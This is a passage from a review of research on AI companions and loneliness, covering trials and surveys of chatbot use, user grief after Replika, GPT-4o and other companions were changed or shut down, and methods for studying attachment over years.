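The results of the week-long experiment and the student trial are more compatible than they look, because the two studies measured loneliness at different points. De Freitas and colleagues measured it immediately after each chat, while Li and colleagues tested whether students were less lonely in general after two weeks. Students in the trial reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing their sentence, so Sam did provide some relief in the moment.

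Guingrich and Graziano also found no lasting benefit. After three weeks, people who had chatted with Replika nearly every day scored no differently on a 20-item loneliness questionnaire from people who had played word games. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues found no wellbeing benefit from a warmer AI.

One six-week trial, cited by De Freitas, did find that students who had a wellness companion app became less lonely than students who didn't. But the students without the app were given no other activity in its place, and a daily diary or a weekly email might have helped too.

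### Four surveys over twelve months

None of these experiments lasted longer than six weeks, but Folk and Dunn (2026) followed people for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed adults four times, about four months apart, and 2,149 people answered at least once. Their average age was 40, and half lived in the United Kingdom, 28 per cent in the United States, 14 per cent in Canada and 8 per cent in Australia. Of these participants, 979 completed all four surveys, 466 completed three and 704 completed one or two.

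According to Hedrih, people reported in the surveys how often they had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt from other people during that time. They also completed a broader measure of social connection and reported major events such as moving house, a breakup or the birth of a child.

Unlike the Character.AI study, this one recruited people whether or not they used a companion. In each survey, 26 to 30 per cent of participants had used a chatbot socially, and the average frequency of use did not change significantly over the year.

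These figures could stay steady even if different people were using chatbots each time. Suppose 28 people out of 100 use chatbots socially in every survey. They could be the same 28 throughout, which would suggest lasting habits. Or 20 of them could stop after each survey and 20 new people could take their place, which would suggest that most people try a chatbot for a few months and then lose interest.

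"Social purposes" is also a broad category that includes regular conversation, companionship and asking for advice on life decisions. Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to accept a job would count as a social user, even if they felt no attachment to the chatbot. The study therefore measures a kind of use rather than emotional attachment.

### How a change in one survey predicts the next

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, so comparing users with non-users wouldn't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn instead looked at whether changes in chatbot use came before changes in loneliness, and vice versa.

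Suppose a woman normally talks to a chatbot about once a month and rates her isolation at 3 out of 7. In the May survey, she reports talking to it twice a week. If her isolation has risen to 4 by September, while similar people whose use didn't change still average 3, her increased use came before her increased isolation. To test the opposite direction, the researchers would check whether someone whose isolation had risen by May was using chatbots more by September. Either pattern would need to appear across many people to be informative.

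Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

Average social use of chatbots did not increase over the year, so there is little sign of a spiral in which lonely people turn to a chatbot, become lonelier and turn to it even more. A few people could still have been getting steadily worse while others lost interest and stopped. Folk also warned against using the word "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be responsible for the pattern.

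The study lasted a year, but these links cover only four months at a time. They don't show how lonely someone would be after using a chatbot heavily for the whole year. The effect might build up, stay small, or disappear as the person got used to the chatbot.

### Two measures of loneliness, two results

On the broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but greater use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first pattern appears on both measures.

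In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn suggests that the broader measure is closer to a person's self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change much in a few months. Someone might feel cut off this summer and still think of herself as having good friends. This is plausible, and it would mean that chatbots affect passing feelings more than settled ones.

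But the single question may also have produced a false effect, because one question is a rough measure of how isolated someone feels. Suppose a man becomes very lonely in spring but chooses a number that understates it, and then starts talking to a chatbot. In autumn he is just as lonely but answers more accurately. The chatbot will seem to have made him lonelier, even though his loneliness came first. A longer and more stable measure would be more likely to detect his loneliness in spring, so the apparent effect would shrink. This could be why the effect appeared on only one of the two measures.

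Chance is another possible explanation. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns rather than testing one firm prediction. The more relationships researchers examine, the more likely they are to find one that wouldn't show up again. For this reason, Folk and Dunn "urge caution" about strong conclusions.

### Other explanations for the link

Something else could make people both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn used the surveys to check some obvious candidates. People who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more, and none of the other events predicted more chatbot use either. So a divorce or a move to a new city probably doesn't explain much of the link between loneliness and chatbot use. Depression, illness or a falling-out with a close friend could still explain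 much of it.

De Freitas objects that the study didn't compare AI with anything else. People who started watching more television might also have felt more isolated four months later. If so, the problem would be more time alone with a screen, and chatbots would be no worse than television. De Freitas has published more favourable results about companions, but the criticism is fair and applies to most long-term research on them.

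Folk thinks that conversations with AI may be replacing more rewarding conversations with people. This fits the year-long Character.AI study, in which Zhang and colleagues linked heavier use to less time with other people and lower wellbeing.

But some social use could have the opposite effect. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment from Dunn's laboratory, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who used an AI for something irrelevant. Asking a chatbot how to apologise to a sister is different from talking to it to avoid calling her, but Folk and Dunn's measure combined advice with companionship. A small average effect could therefore hide benefits for some people and harm to others.

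The randomised trials don't establish whether chatbots make people lonelier over the long term. In trials lasting up to three weeks, people assigned to a chatbot became no lonelier than people who played word games or kept a diary. The harm may take months to appear, it may affect only people who turn to chatbots by choice when they are already struggling, or chatbots may not cause it. A trial that randomly assigned people to use or not use a companion for at least four months would help to separate these possibilities.

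### A student survey with different results

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) found more mixed results. It surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart, and asked how supported they felt by AI chat tools. Students who felt more supported in the second survey were somewhat less lonely in the third than their earlier answers would predict (−0.17 standard deviations). Between the first and second surveys, the link was close to zero and not statistically significant.

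Feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more social anxiety in both periods, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. A student might therefore find a chatbot comforting and also find it harder to talk to classmates. Hu measured how supported students felt, while Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots. Someone can use a chatbot often without feeling very supported by it, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

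Hu's results warrant more caution than Folk and Dunn's. The method can't fully separate changes in one student from lasting differences between students, and a model designed to do so produced no usable result. It is also odd that the share of students above the cut-off for moderate symptoms rose from 55.0 to 72.9 per cent between the second and third surveys, while the average depression score barely changed (12.39 and 12.45).

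Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness among students who already had plenty of support from family and friends, but not among those who had little. One would expect the opposite if chatbots mainly helped people with nobody else to talk to. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

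## When a companion is changed or shut down

The year-long surveys covered chatbots that people could still use whenever they liked, so an attachment could easily have gone unnoticed. Attachment is more likely to show when the company changes the chatbot or shuts it down. People who used it only out of habit will be annoyed for a few days and find something else to do, while those who were attached will miss it and want that particular chatbot back.

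Researchers can't easily take away people's AI companions to study how they react, but companies sometimes change or shut down companions. Because the company chooses the date, events in users' own lives are unlikely to explain why thousands of them become upset in the same week.

### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic roleplay worldwide without telling users. Companions that had flirted with paying subscribers now replied, "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

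De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums in January and February 2023. The daily number of negative posts rose from 23 before the update to 141 after it. Positive posts rose too, from 24 to 60, though many of these were jokes about the new behaviour or fond memories of the old. The negative share of all posts rose from about 25 to 38 per cent. It did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update that June, so neither the season nor updates in general can explain the increase.

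The researchers read 100 posts that a language model had labelled sad. Sixty-five expressed sadness explicitly, and in 40 the user linked it to losing their Replika altogether. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13 per cent) to 63 (0.65 per cent), and posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321. Many people were evidently grieving, but many had also paid for a feature and wanted their money back.

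The final version of this research, *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 and added data on OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that the study covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. The starting figure for Replika is about half that in the earlier version, so the size of the increase seems to depend on how the researchers selected or sorted the posts. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 per cent on Replika forums and 15 per cent on ChatGPT forums also used terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though these terms don't establish a diagnosis.

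De Freitas also reports that people who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for its earlier version. Attachment theory predicts this, but the researchers measured attachment, mental health and longing from the same posts. People who write openly about their feelings are more likely to mention both a bond and depression.

The mix of people posting also differed before and after Replika changed. The number of posts per day quadrupled after the change, and people who didn't mind it had little reason to post. Replika had about 2.5 million active users, so roughly one in 660 posted on these forums in the two months. The posts are good evidence that some people grieved for their companion, but we can't tell from them whether this was one user in ten or one in a thousand. The memorial services for AIBO have the same limitation.

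### Mourning compared with disappointment

Surveys can ask everyone the same question, including people who would never post about their feelings. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that Replika, a pet and several favourite products had ceased to exist. On scales that ran up to 100, participants rated first how disappointed they would be, then how much they would mourn. This order was meant to let people who would only be disappointed say so before they rated mourning.

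| Imagined loss | Mourning | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| A pet | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Replika | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| A favourite brand | 46.6 | 63.8 |

People expected to mourn Replika more than their favourite app, car, voice assistant, game character or brand, and only a pet more than Replika. The differences were moderate, at 0.57 standard deviations between Replika and a brand and 0.45 between a pet and Replika. People expected to be as disappointed to lose their favourite app (75.4) as to lose Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more, so disappointment alone can't account for the mourning scores.

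However, how often people used something accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in expected mourning, while the kind of thing it was accounted for about 6 per cent. People may expect to mourn Replika partly because they spend so much time with it. Replika's chief executive also helped to recruit the participants through the company's own Reddit and Discord communities, where keen users gather. The participants were also predicting their feelings, and people may recover from a loss sooner than they expect.

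The researchers then ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. For some, the companion became cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. For others, it stayed the same. The researchers also told half of each group that they could go back to the old version. These are the average mourning scores:

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
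| Companion stays the same | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Random assignment means the coldness caused the difference, at least in people's imaginations. The option to go back reduced mourning but did not remove it. Among people whose companion hadn't changed, the option slightly increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a change.

In another experiment, with 302 users, even a plain improvement led to slightly more mourning. People who imagined a companion that understood language better scored 21.4 for mourning, compared with 13.9 for those who imagined no change. The score was 40.0 when the improved companion could also love hundreds of other users at once. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people mourn when they feel the companion is no longer the same one. That would explain how a better model could still upset some users.

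### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, many under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

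The 0.1 per cent figure is consistent with most people having moved on, and with a small group having stayed attached. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Using an older model took more commitment than posting a hashtag, because they had to seek it out every day while newer ones were available.

Replacing the old model with GPT-5 also came close to testing whether a substitute would help, because OpenAI gave people a newer and generally more capable model on the day it took the old one away. Anyone who used ChatGPT only for what it could do should have been satisfied, unless GPT-5 was worse at their particular task. Some people said it was, so rejecting GPT-5 isn't always a sign of attachment.

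*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts with the hashtag, collected from 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. About 40 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify contained a reason, and a post could be counted under two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
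|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

The relationship was the most common reason by a small margin, appearing in about 15 per cent of the posts that could be classified. The average account posted ten times, so a few very upset people could have strongly influenced these figures.

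### Separating grief from anger

Anger at a company can look like grief, especially when people are trying to change the company's mind, because "You killed my friend" is a stronger protest than "I preferred the old version". Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, tried to separate the two in 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6 per cent did both.

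Lai then identified posts in which users complained about losing the choice of model. These posts were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7 against 14.9 per cent), but not significantly more likely to use the language of friendship and loss. If grief had been mainly a way of expressing anger about the forced change, that language would probably have been more common in these posts. The test is rough, because it relied on matching words and phrases, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. But it suggests that some of the grief was more than a protest tactic.

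The pattern on Reddit is similar. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) identified 1,332 posts complaining about GPT-5, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. About 30 per cent of these (406) also involved companionship, therapy or some other emotional engagement. The studies count different things, but in all of them a substantial minority wrote about a relationship. Most of the backlash was about something else, such as broken routines, worse answers or being given no say.

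### A bond's age

A strong reaction doesn't show how long a bond has lasted. One participant whom Chandra and colleagues paid to confide in ChatGPT cried when saying goodbye after five weeks. A Replika user who was in tears in February 2023 might have had the app for three years or only since Christmas. Nobody could have been attached to GPT-4o for more than 15 months when OpenAI first removed it.

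De Freitas and colleagues found that subscribers mourned more when they felt their companion had changed, but some subscribers may have joined only recently. A useful comparison would be between newcomers and people who had been posting about their Replika for years. If the long-time posters reacted more strongly, that would suggest that bonds deepen with time, or that people with weak bonds had already left. If newcomers were just as upset, we could learn little from the loss about whether attachment lasts.

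### When the company fails

Users still have a companion after an update, even if they don't like it, but they may lose it entirely if the company closes. Moxie was a talking robot for children made by the American company Embodied, which announced in December 2024 that it was shutting down. The robot depended on the company's servers for conversation, so Moxie's families, unlike those with a Luka, could not choose when to stop using it.

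*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Moxie as a case in which a company encouraged attachment without preparing people for the end, and substantial distress followed. This is evidence of separation distress, but it doesn't show how many of the children were upset or for how long. Some may also have been reacting to how their parents broke the news, since a child who hears that a robot is going to die will probably take it harder than one who hears that it has stopped working.

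Character.AI has not shut down so far, but its users have had a warning that it could. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December, it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction with an offer of over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company says the platform will continue to operate.

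*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that the deal covers 21 million user accounts and that state regulators oppose it. Minors' accounts and data will not pass to the buyer, according to *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (24matins, 2026). *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sale goes through.

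Adults have not yet lost their companions in the bankruptcy, but they could if the sale collapses or if the new owner changes the models so much that familiar characters seem like different people. Users under 18 may lose whatever they had saved in their accounts even if the sale succeeds.

### Moving a companion somewhere else

People who lose a companion can try to rebuild it, and because this takes work, it is better evidence of attachment than an angry post. Users of the companion app Soulmate had some notice before it closed in 2023. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, heard from dozens of them in the days before and after. Most coped by saving their companion's personality so that they could recreate it on another platform. Banks told Scientific American that they expressed deep grief but understood that the chatbot was not a real person.

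Yuan and colleagues studied a larger wave of losses in China, where several big providers restricted or withdrew user-created companions before new national rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They read 89 posts on the social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. Others copied character descriptions, chat histories, pictures and voice recordings to another service, asked the companion to summarise its personality, and tested whether the new version remembered their past together.

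Moving a companion to a new platform didn't always work. One person felt that the companion there was someone different from the one they knew. Another, who had talked to theirs for nearly three years, doubted that a copy with the same memories and character would be the same companion. The second person's account is rare evidence of a bond that had lasted for years, although it is a single comment.

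*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed posts from a Reddit community in which some people described transferring their partner to GPT-5 successfully, while others thought it was almost impossible. Companions could also seem to change without a new model. One user wrote that after time away, "he feels kinda...different?" The software may have changed, or the user may have remembered the companion as warmer than it was.

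Only 2.3 per cent of the #keep4o posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to 4o. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who believes this cannot move the companion elsewhere, whereas a Soulmate user who thought of the companion as a personality could.

After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the model remained available through the API, the interface that software developers use, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu points out that OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API on 17 February, and that the latest fixed version still on offer dates from November 2024. People with enough technical skill could therefore still talk to GPT-4o, but perhaps not to the version they had used in ChatGPT.

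### Whether the grief fades

The evidence on what happens to people later is poor. De Freitas and colleagues found that the share of Replika posts that were negative stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, apart from one day. But their data stopped at the end of February, less than four weeks after the change, so they could not have found a longer effect. Luka didn't offer people their old companions back until 24 March, so the study also couldn't measure how many accepted, or whether the companion still felt the same after seven weeks of rejection.

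*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) found that the negative share of Reddit posts about ChatGPT rose by 10.3 percentage points around the release of GPT-5. The share fell partway back after GPT-5.1 came out later in 2025, which the paper describes as people calming down more than becoming enthusiastic.

However, the #keep4o campaign was busiest in February 2026, when OpenAI permanently retired the model, six months after first removing it. Posting then declined gradually through March. So the feeling behind the campaign did not simply fade in the autumn, although some of the February protesters may not have protested in August.

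All of these studies count posts, and a person who stops posting may have recovered, found another companion, or given up hope of changing OpenAI's decision while missing GPT-4o as much as before. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users get no closure when these relationships end and describe grief comparable to losing a person. If the lack of closure prolongs grief, some people's grief might outlast the public complaints. To find out, researchers would have to contact the same people again months later, which none of these studies did.

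Zhang and colleagues may soon be able to study this better. In two surveys, they have already asked Character.AI users how sorry they would be if chatbots were no longer available. If the new owner changes or closes the service, a third survey could show whether the users who expected to be sorry were the ones who grieved, and a fourth could show whether they were still grieving six months later.

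## Why the studies disagree and how to measure attachment over years

Some people were still campaigning for GPT-4o six months after OpenAI first removed it, but most of the people the Princeton researchers asked to use Replika stopped as soon as the study ended. The table below lists the main studies that followed or revisited the same people.

| Study and companion | Length | People at start and end | What researchers measured | What changed |
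|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wada and colleagues, PARO | First year of five | 14 to 11 | Mood, depression | Mood still improved after sessions; attendance fell |
| De Graaf and colleagues, Karotz | 6 months | 21 to 7 (interviews) | Opinions, experiences | Opinions fell, then rose; talk of attachment grew |
| Sung and colleagues, Roomba | 6 months | 30 to 29 households | Use, social behaviour | Play faded; cleaning lasted |
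| Zhao and McEwen, Luka | 4 years | 20 to 19 families | Use and feelings, from memory | Use fell; 18 families kept the robot |
| Nagata and colleagues, RoBoHoN | 18 months | 5 to 5 | Loneliness, wish to keep it | Loneliness fell for some; four wanted to keep it |
| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika or word games | 3 weeks, then a survey 4 weeks later | 183 to 130 | Use, loneliness | Most stopped using Replika; no effect on loneliness |
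| Kirk and colleagues, warm or cold AI | 4 weeks | 2,028 to 1,820 | Enjoyment, attachment, wellbeing | Enjoyment of warm AI fell; sadness at stopping rose |
| Zhang and colleagues, Character.AI | 12 months | 1,182 to 439 | Use mixed with feelings, wellbeing | Average involvement seemed to fall; people kept their rank |
| Folk and Dunn, any chatbot | 12 months | 2,149 to 979 (all four surveys) | Social use, loneliness | Average use held steady |

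The studies disagree partly because some measured use and others asked about loss. Use usually fell or levelled off in the studies that tracked it, except in Folk and Dunn's survey, where new users could replace those who stopped. Feelings about losing the companion were more likely to persist, as they did among the remaining Karotz owners, most of the women in Osaka and the Character.AI users. None of the studies above that lasted a year or more used an attachment questionnaire.

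### Different measures, machines and users

Use can also be measured in different ways. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups, so a researcher who recorded only session length could miss the difference in how often they used chatbots.

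It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from technology. People quickly lost interest in scripted companions such as Karotz and Mitsuku, while some users of later chatbots reported growing attachment. But Karotz was a rabbit-shaped robot that researchers delivered to people's homes, whereas many chatbot users sought company on their phones. A fairer test would put the same robot in two groups of homes, with scripted replies in one group and a language model in the other.

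Adding a language model may not remove the old complaints about companion robots. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a study of a robot with a language model, involving 17 older people in London and eight outpatients in Osaka. They valued the prospect of company but were concerned about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation, much as RoBoHoN's users had been.

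The same review found both positive and null results for companion robots. In a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, loneliness and depression improved more among those with a care robot than among those without one. In a study of the Hyodol doll, some groups of users scored lower on both, but the changes were not statistically significant. Studies this small will sometimes disagree by chance, even if the robots work equally well.

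Studies that assign people a companion also answer a different question from surveys of people who chose one. When researchers give a companion to everyone who signs up, they learn how it affects a typical volunteer, who may never have wanted one. Surveys of existing users cover people who did want one, but researchers can't easily tell from them how the companion affected those people.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) tried to avoid this problem by analysing users' language for a year before and a year after they first mentioned using a companion, then comparing the changes with those in similar people. Users' language became more emotional and more focused on other people, but it also contained more signs of grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

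This method removes any constant difference between the groups, but it assumes that without the companion both groups would have changed by the same amount. That may be wrong for a man who downloads a companion the week his wife leaves, because he would probably have written more about loneliness anyway. Matching helps only if the researchers can see the breakup in the data or find someone else going through one.

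### How dropout can create a trend

Suppose 100 people rate their attachment to a companion from 0 to 100. Forty of them score 70 and the other 60 score 30, so the average is 46. A year later, five people from the first group and 45 from the second have left the study. The remaining 35 and 15 give the same scores as before, but their average is 58, so attachment seems to have grown by 12 points.

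This is survivorship bias, and it can also lower the average. If 35 of the strongly attached people and 15 of the others had left, the average would have dropped to 34. The Karotz study probably lost people who disliked the robot, while the Character.AI study lost more of its intense users. So the two studies could have found opposite trends even if people's feelings had changed in the same way.

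Comparing the same people at both times solves the problem in this example, because the 50 who stayed also averaged 58 at the start. But it doesn't help when people leave because their feelings have changed. Suppose 20 of the 40 attached people stop caring and quit before the second survey, while everyone who remains scores the same as before. The researchers would conclude that attachment had lasted, even though it had faded in half of the people who had it.

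Statistical corrections for dropout estimate how the missing people would have answered. Zhang and colleagues used the Heckman correction, which has two steps. The first model uses answers from the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return. The second model predicts how involved people are a year later, and it includes a term that is larger for people who were unlikely to return but did. Their answers are the best clue to what similar people who didn't return would have said.

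The correction for dropout assumes that the unmeasured reasons for returning and the unmeasured influences on later involvement jointly follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. Nobody can check this for people who never came back. The correction also works much better if something affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to how attached they are.

Correcting for dropout in the Character.AI study calls for a variable that affects who returned but not how attached they were. The best candidate is the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific, the survey website. Each extra standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of returning. But someone who fills in surveys for hours a day may also have more time for chatbots and see fewer people, which could make the correction wrong. A future study could offer a random half of its participants more money for the follow-up. The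 extra payment would affect who came back, but there is little reason to think it would affect how they felt about a chatbot.

Dropout could have biased the Character.AI results in either direction. Intense users were less likely to return, but the model also estimated that the unmeasured reasons for returning were correlated with greater involvement a year later (0.29 to 0.37), which would have the opposite effect. When so many people are missing, researchers should also report the range of possible answers, which for the share of Character.AI users who carried on is 28 to 91 per cent.

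### Changes within a person

To learn whether a companion is helping someone, researchers need to compare how lonely that person is at different times. Suppose Anna chats to a companion for ten minutes a day and is rarely lonely, while Ben chats for an hour a day and is often lonely. Comparing the two suggests that heavier use goes with more loneliness, even though Ben may be less lonely than usual in the months when he chats more than usual.

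A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model estimates each person's usual level of, for example, chatbot use and loneliness. It then tests whether someone who rises above their usual level on one tends to rise or fall on the other by the next survey. The model needs at least three surveys because two don't provide enough information to separate a person's usual level from a temporary change.

*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this model to 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 to 98, surveyed four times between 2011 and 2022. Greater social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey (−0.07 standard deviations), but loneliness did not predict later internet use. Comparing lonelier people with less lonely people would not have been enough to separate these two directions.

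The method removes lasting differences between people, such as shyness, but a bereavement could still change both Ben's loneliness and his chatbot use. The Dutch surveys were several years apart, long enough for a person to become attached to a companion and forget about it between surveys. Three surveys may also be too few in practice, since Hu had three and this model still did not produce a usable result.

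### A study lasting several years

The best time to recruit people is when they first use a companion. The Character.AI study missed everyone who tried the service and quit within a month. Researchers could instead ask a large panel of the public every month whether they have started using a companion, and enrol those who have. More than a quarter of Folk and Dunn's participants used chatbots socially, so there should be plenty of people to enrol. The monthly surveys could also record how lonely people were before they started.

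Some of the panel could join a randomised trial. Researchers would invite people who already wanted a companion, then randomly choose half to get one immediately and half to wait four months. Those waiting could play word games, as in the Princeton study, or text another person. Some would no doubt get bored and download a companion anyway, so researchers would need to ask about that and keep them in their original group for the main analysis.

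Surveys after one month, six months and then every six months for three years would show whether an early change lasted. Three surveys are the minimum, and the questions must stay the same. Researchers who think of a better question halfway through should add it and keep the old one. Zhang and colleagues replaced their question about why people used chatbots with a more informative one, which made answers from the two years hard to compare.

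Keeping people in the study would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues retained 37 per cent of their participants after a year. If a three-year study that began with 1,182 people kept 37 per cent each year, it would finish with about 60. Recruiting people directly and collecting their phone number and a friend's contact details would avoid losing everyone who stops using a survey website.

People who quit the companion should stay in the study, because they may still be attached to it. Researchers should ask why they stopped, whether they miss it and what they do instead, since someone who left because of the price may still want it back. Researchers should ask again a year later, because some people will have returned or started using another companion.

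The study should report five outcomes separately:

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Use | Days used and number of times opened |
| Liking | Ratings from "boring" to "engaging" |
| Attachment | Closeness, comfort, confidence and distress at separation |
| Dependence | Failed attempts to cut down; neglect of sleep, work or friends |
| Wellbeing | Loneliness, depression, life satisfaction and contact with people |

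Fang and colleagues had to measure loneliness and socializing separately to find that people ended the month less lonely but also less sociable. Kirk and colleagues measured wellbeing with short, established questionnaires, including an eight-item loneliness scale and a six-item scale of social connectedness. A longer study could repeat these without tiring participants.

Planned breaks could test attachment in ways that ordinary surveys can't. Participants could go without their companion for a randomly chosen week and report each evening how they felt and whether they had wanted to use it. During that week, half could use an equally capable chatbot with no memory of them. If that satisfied them, they had mostly wanted a chatbot. If they still missed their companion, particularly on a bad day, that would be better evidence of attachment. For comparison, participants should also take a week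 off from something else they use every day, such as a favourite game, because giving up any habit is annoying.

Breaks from the companion could also help to identify habituation. If people enjoy it much more when they return and then tire of it again, repetition was probably part of the reason their enjoyment had faded. If they don't reopen it, they may simply have lost interest.

The researchers would also have to track changes in the companion. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI changed its models during their study. Researchers could send the same test messages from a new account every week and score the replies for warmth, length and willingness to discuss certain topics. Kirk and colleagues used 100 test prompts to compare different models, so the method is practical. It would detect an update, but not how a companion had adapted to one user over hundreds of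 conversations. To track that adaptation, researchers would also need to record what the companion remembered about each person, given Fabes and colleagues' point about the five-hundredth exchange.

Studies like this are rare partly because they are slow. In *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts*, Fraune, Leite and colleagues (2022) advise new researchers to put off detailed case studies, in part because long observation delays publication. This is sensible career advice, but it leaves multi-year work to established teams with secure funding.

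### Questionnaires for attachment and dependence

Researchers can choose from several new scales. The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) comes from *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* by Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026). The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS), from Waseda University, measures anxiety and avoidance, and *Beyond Overlap* gives one of its items. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) covers the LLM-D12, which has separate parts for relationships and practical tasks. The last two statements below come from scales that Milton and colleagues tested.

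| Scale | Sample statement | What agreement might mean |
|---|---|---|
| HAABI | "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me" | A bond, or a belief about AI |
| EHARS | "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection" | Anxiety about the relationship |
| LLM-D12 | "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" | Comfort, with or without dependence |
| Affective Dependence Scale | "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" | Dependence, as the person understands it |
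| AI Dependence Scale | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | Withdrawal or separation distress |

Scales that seem to measure the same thing can rank people quite differently. Among 474 people who had an emotional relationship with an AI, HAABI scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the anxiety part of EHARS, so the two scores shared about 29% of their variation. Two studies of the same people could disagree about who was most attached if each used a different one of these scales.

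Chen and colleagues built the HAABI from interviews with 52 Chinese users and tested it on 673 others. Its 20 statements cover whether the relationship feels real, anxiety about separation, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. People who regarded AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for those who regarded it as a friend, partner or relative. The second group has little room to score higher, so the scale could miss a bond that deepened over several years.

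Changes to the product could also affect HAABI scores. Five statements concern romance, including one about starting sexual conversations. If a company banned erotic roleplay, as Replika's did, users might score lower even if they were as attached as ever. After an update, users might also agree less with the statement about being upset when the AI fails to understand, because the AI had improved. For a long study, separate scores for the scale's four parts would be more useful than the total.

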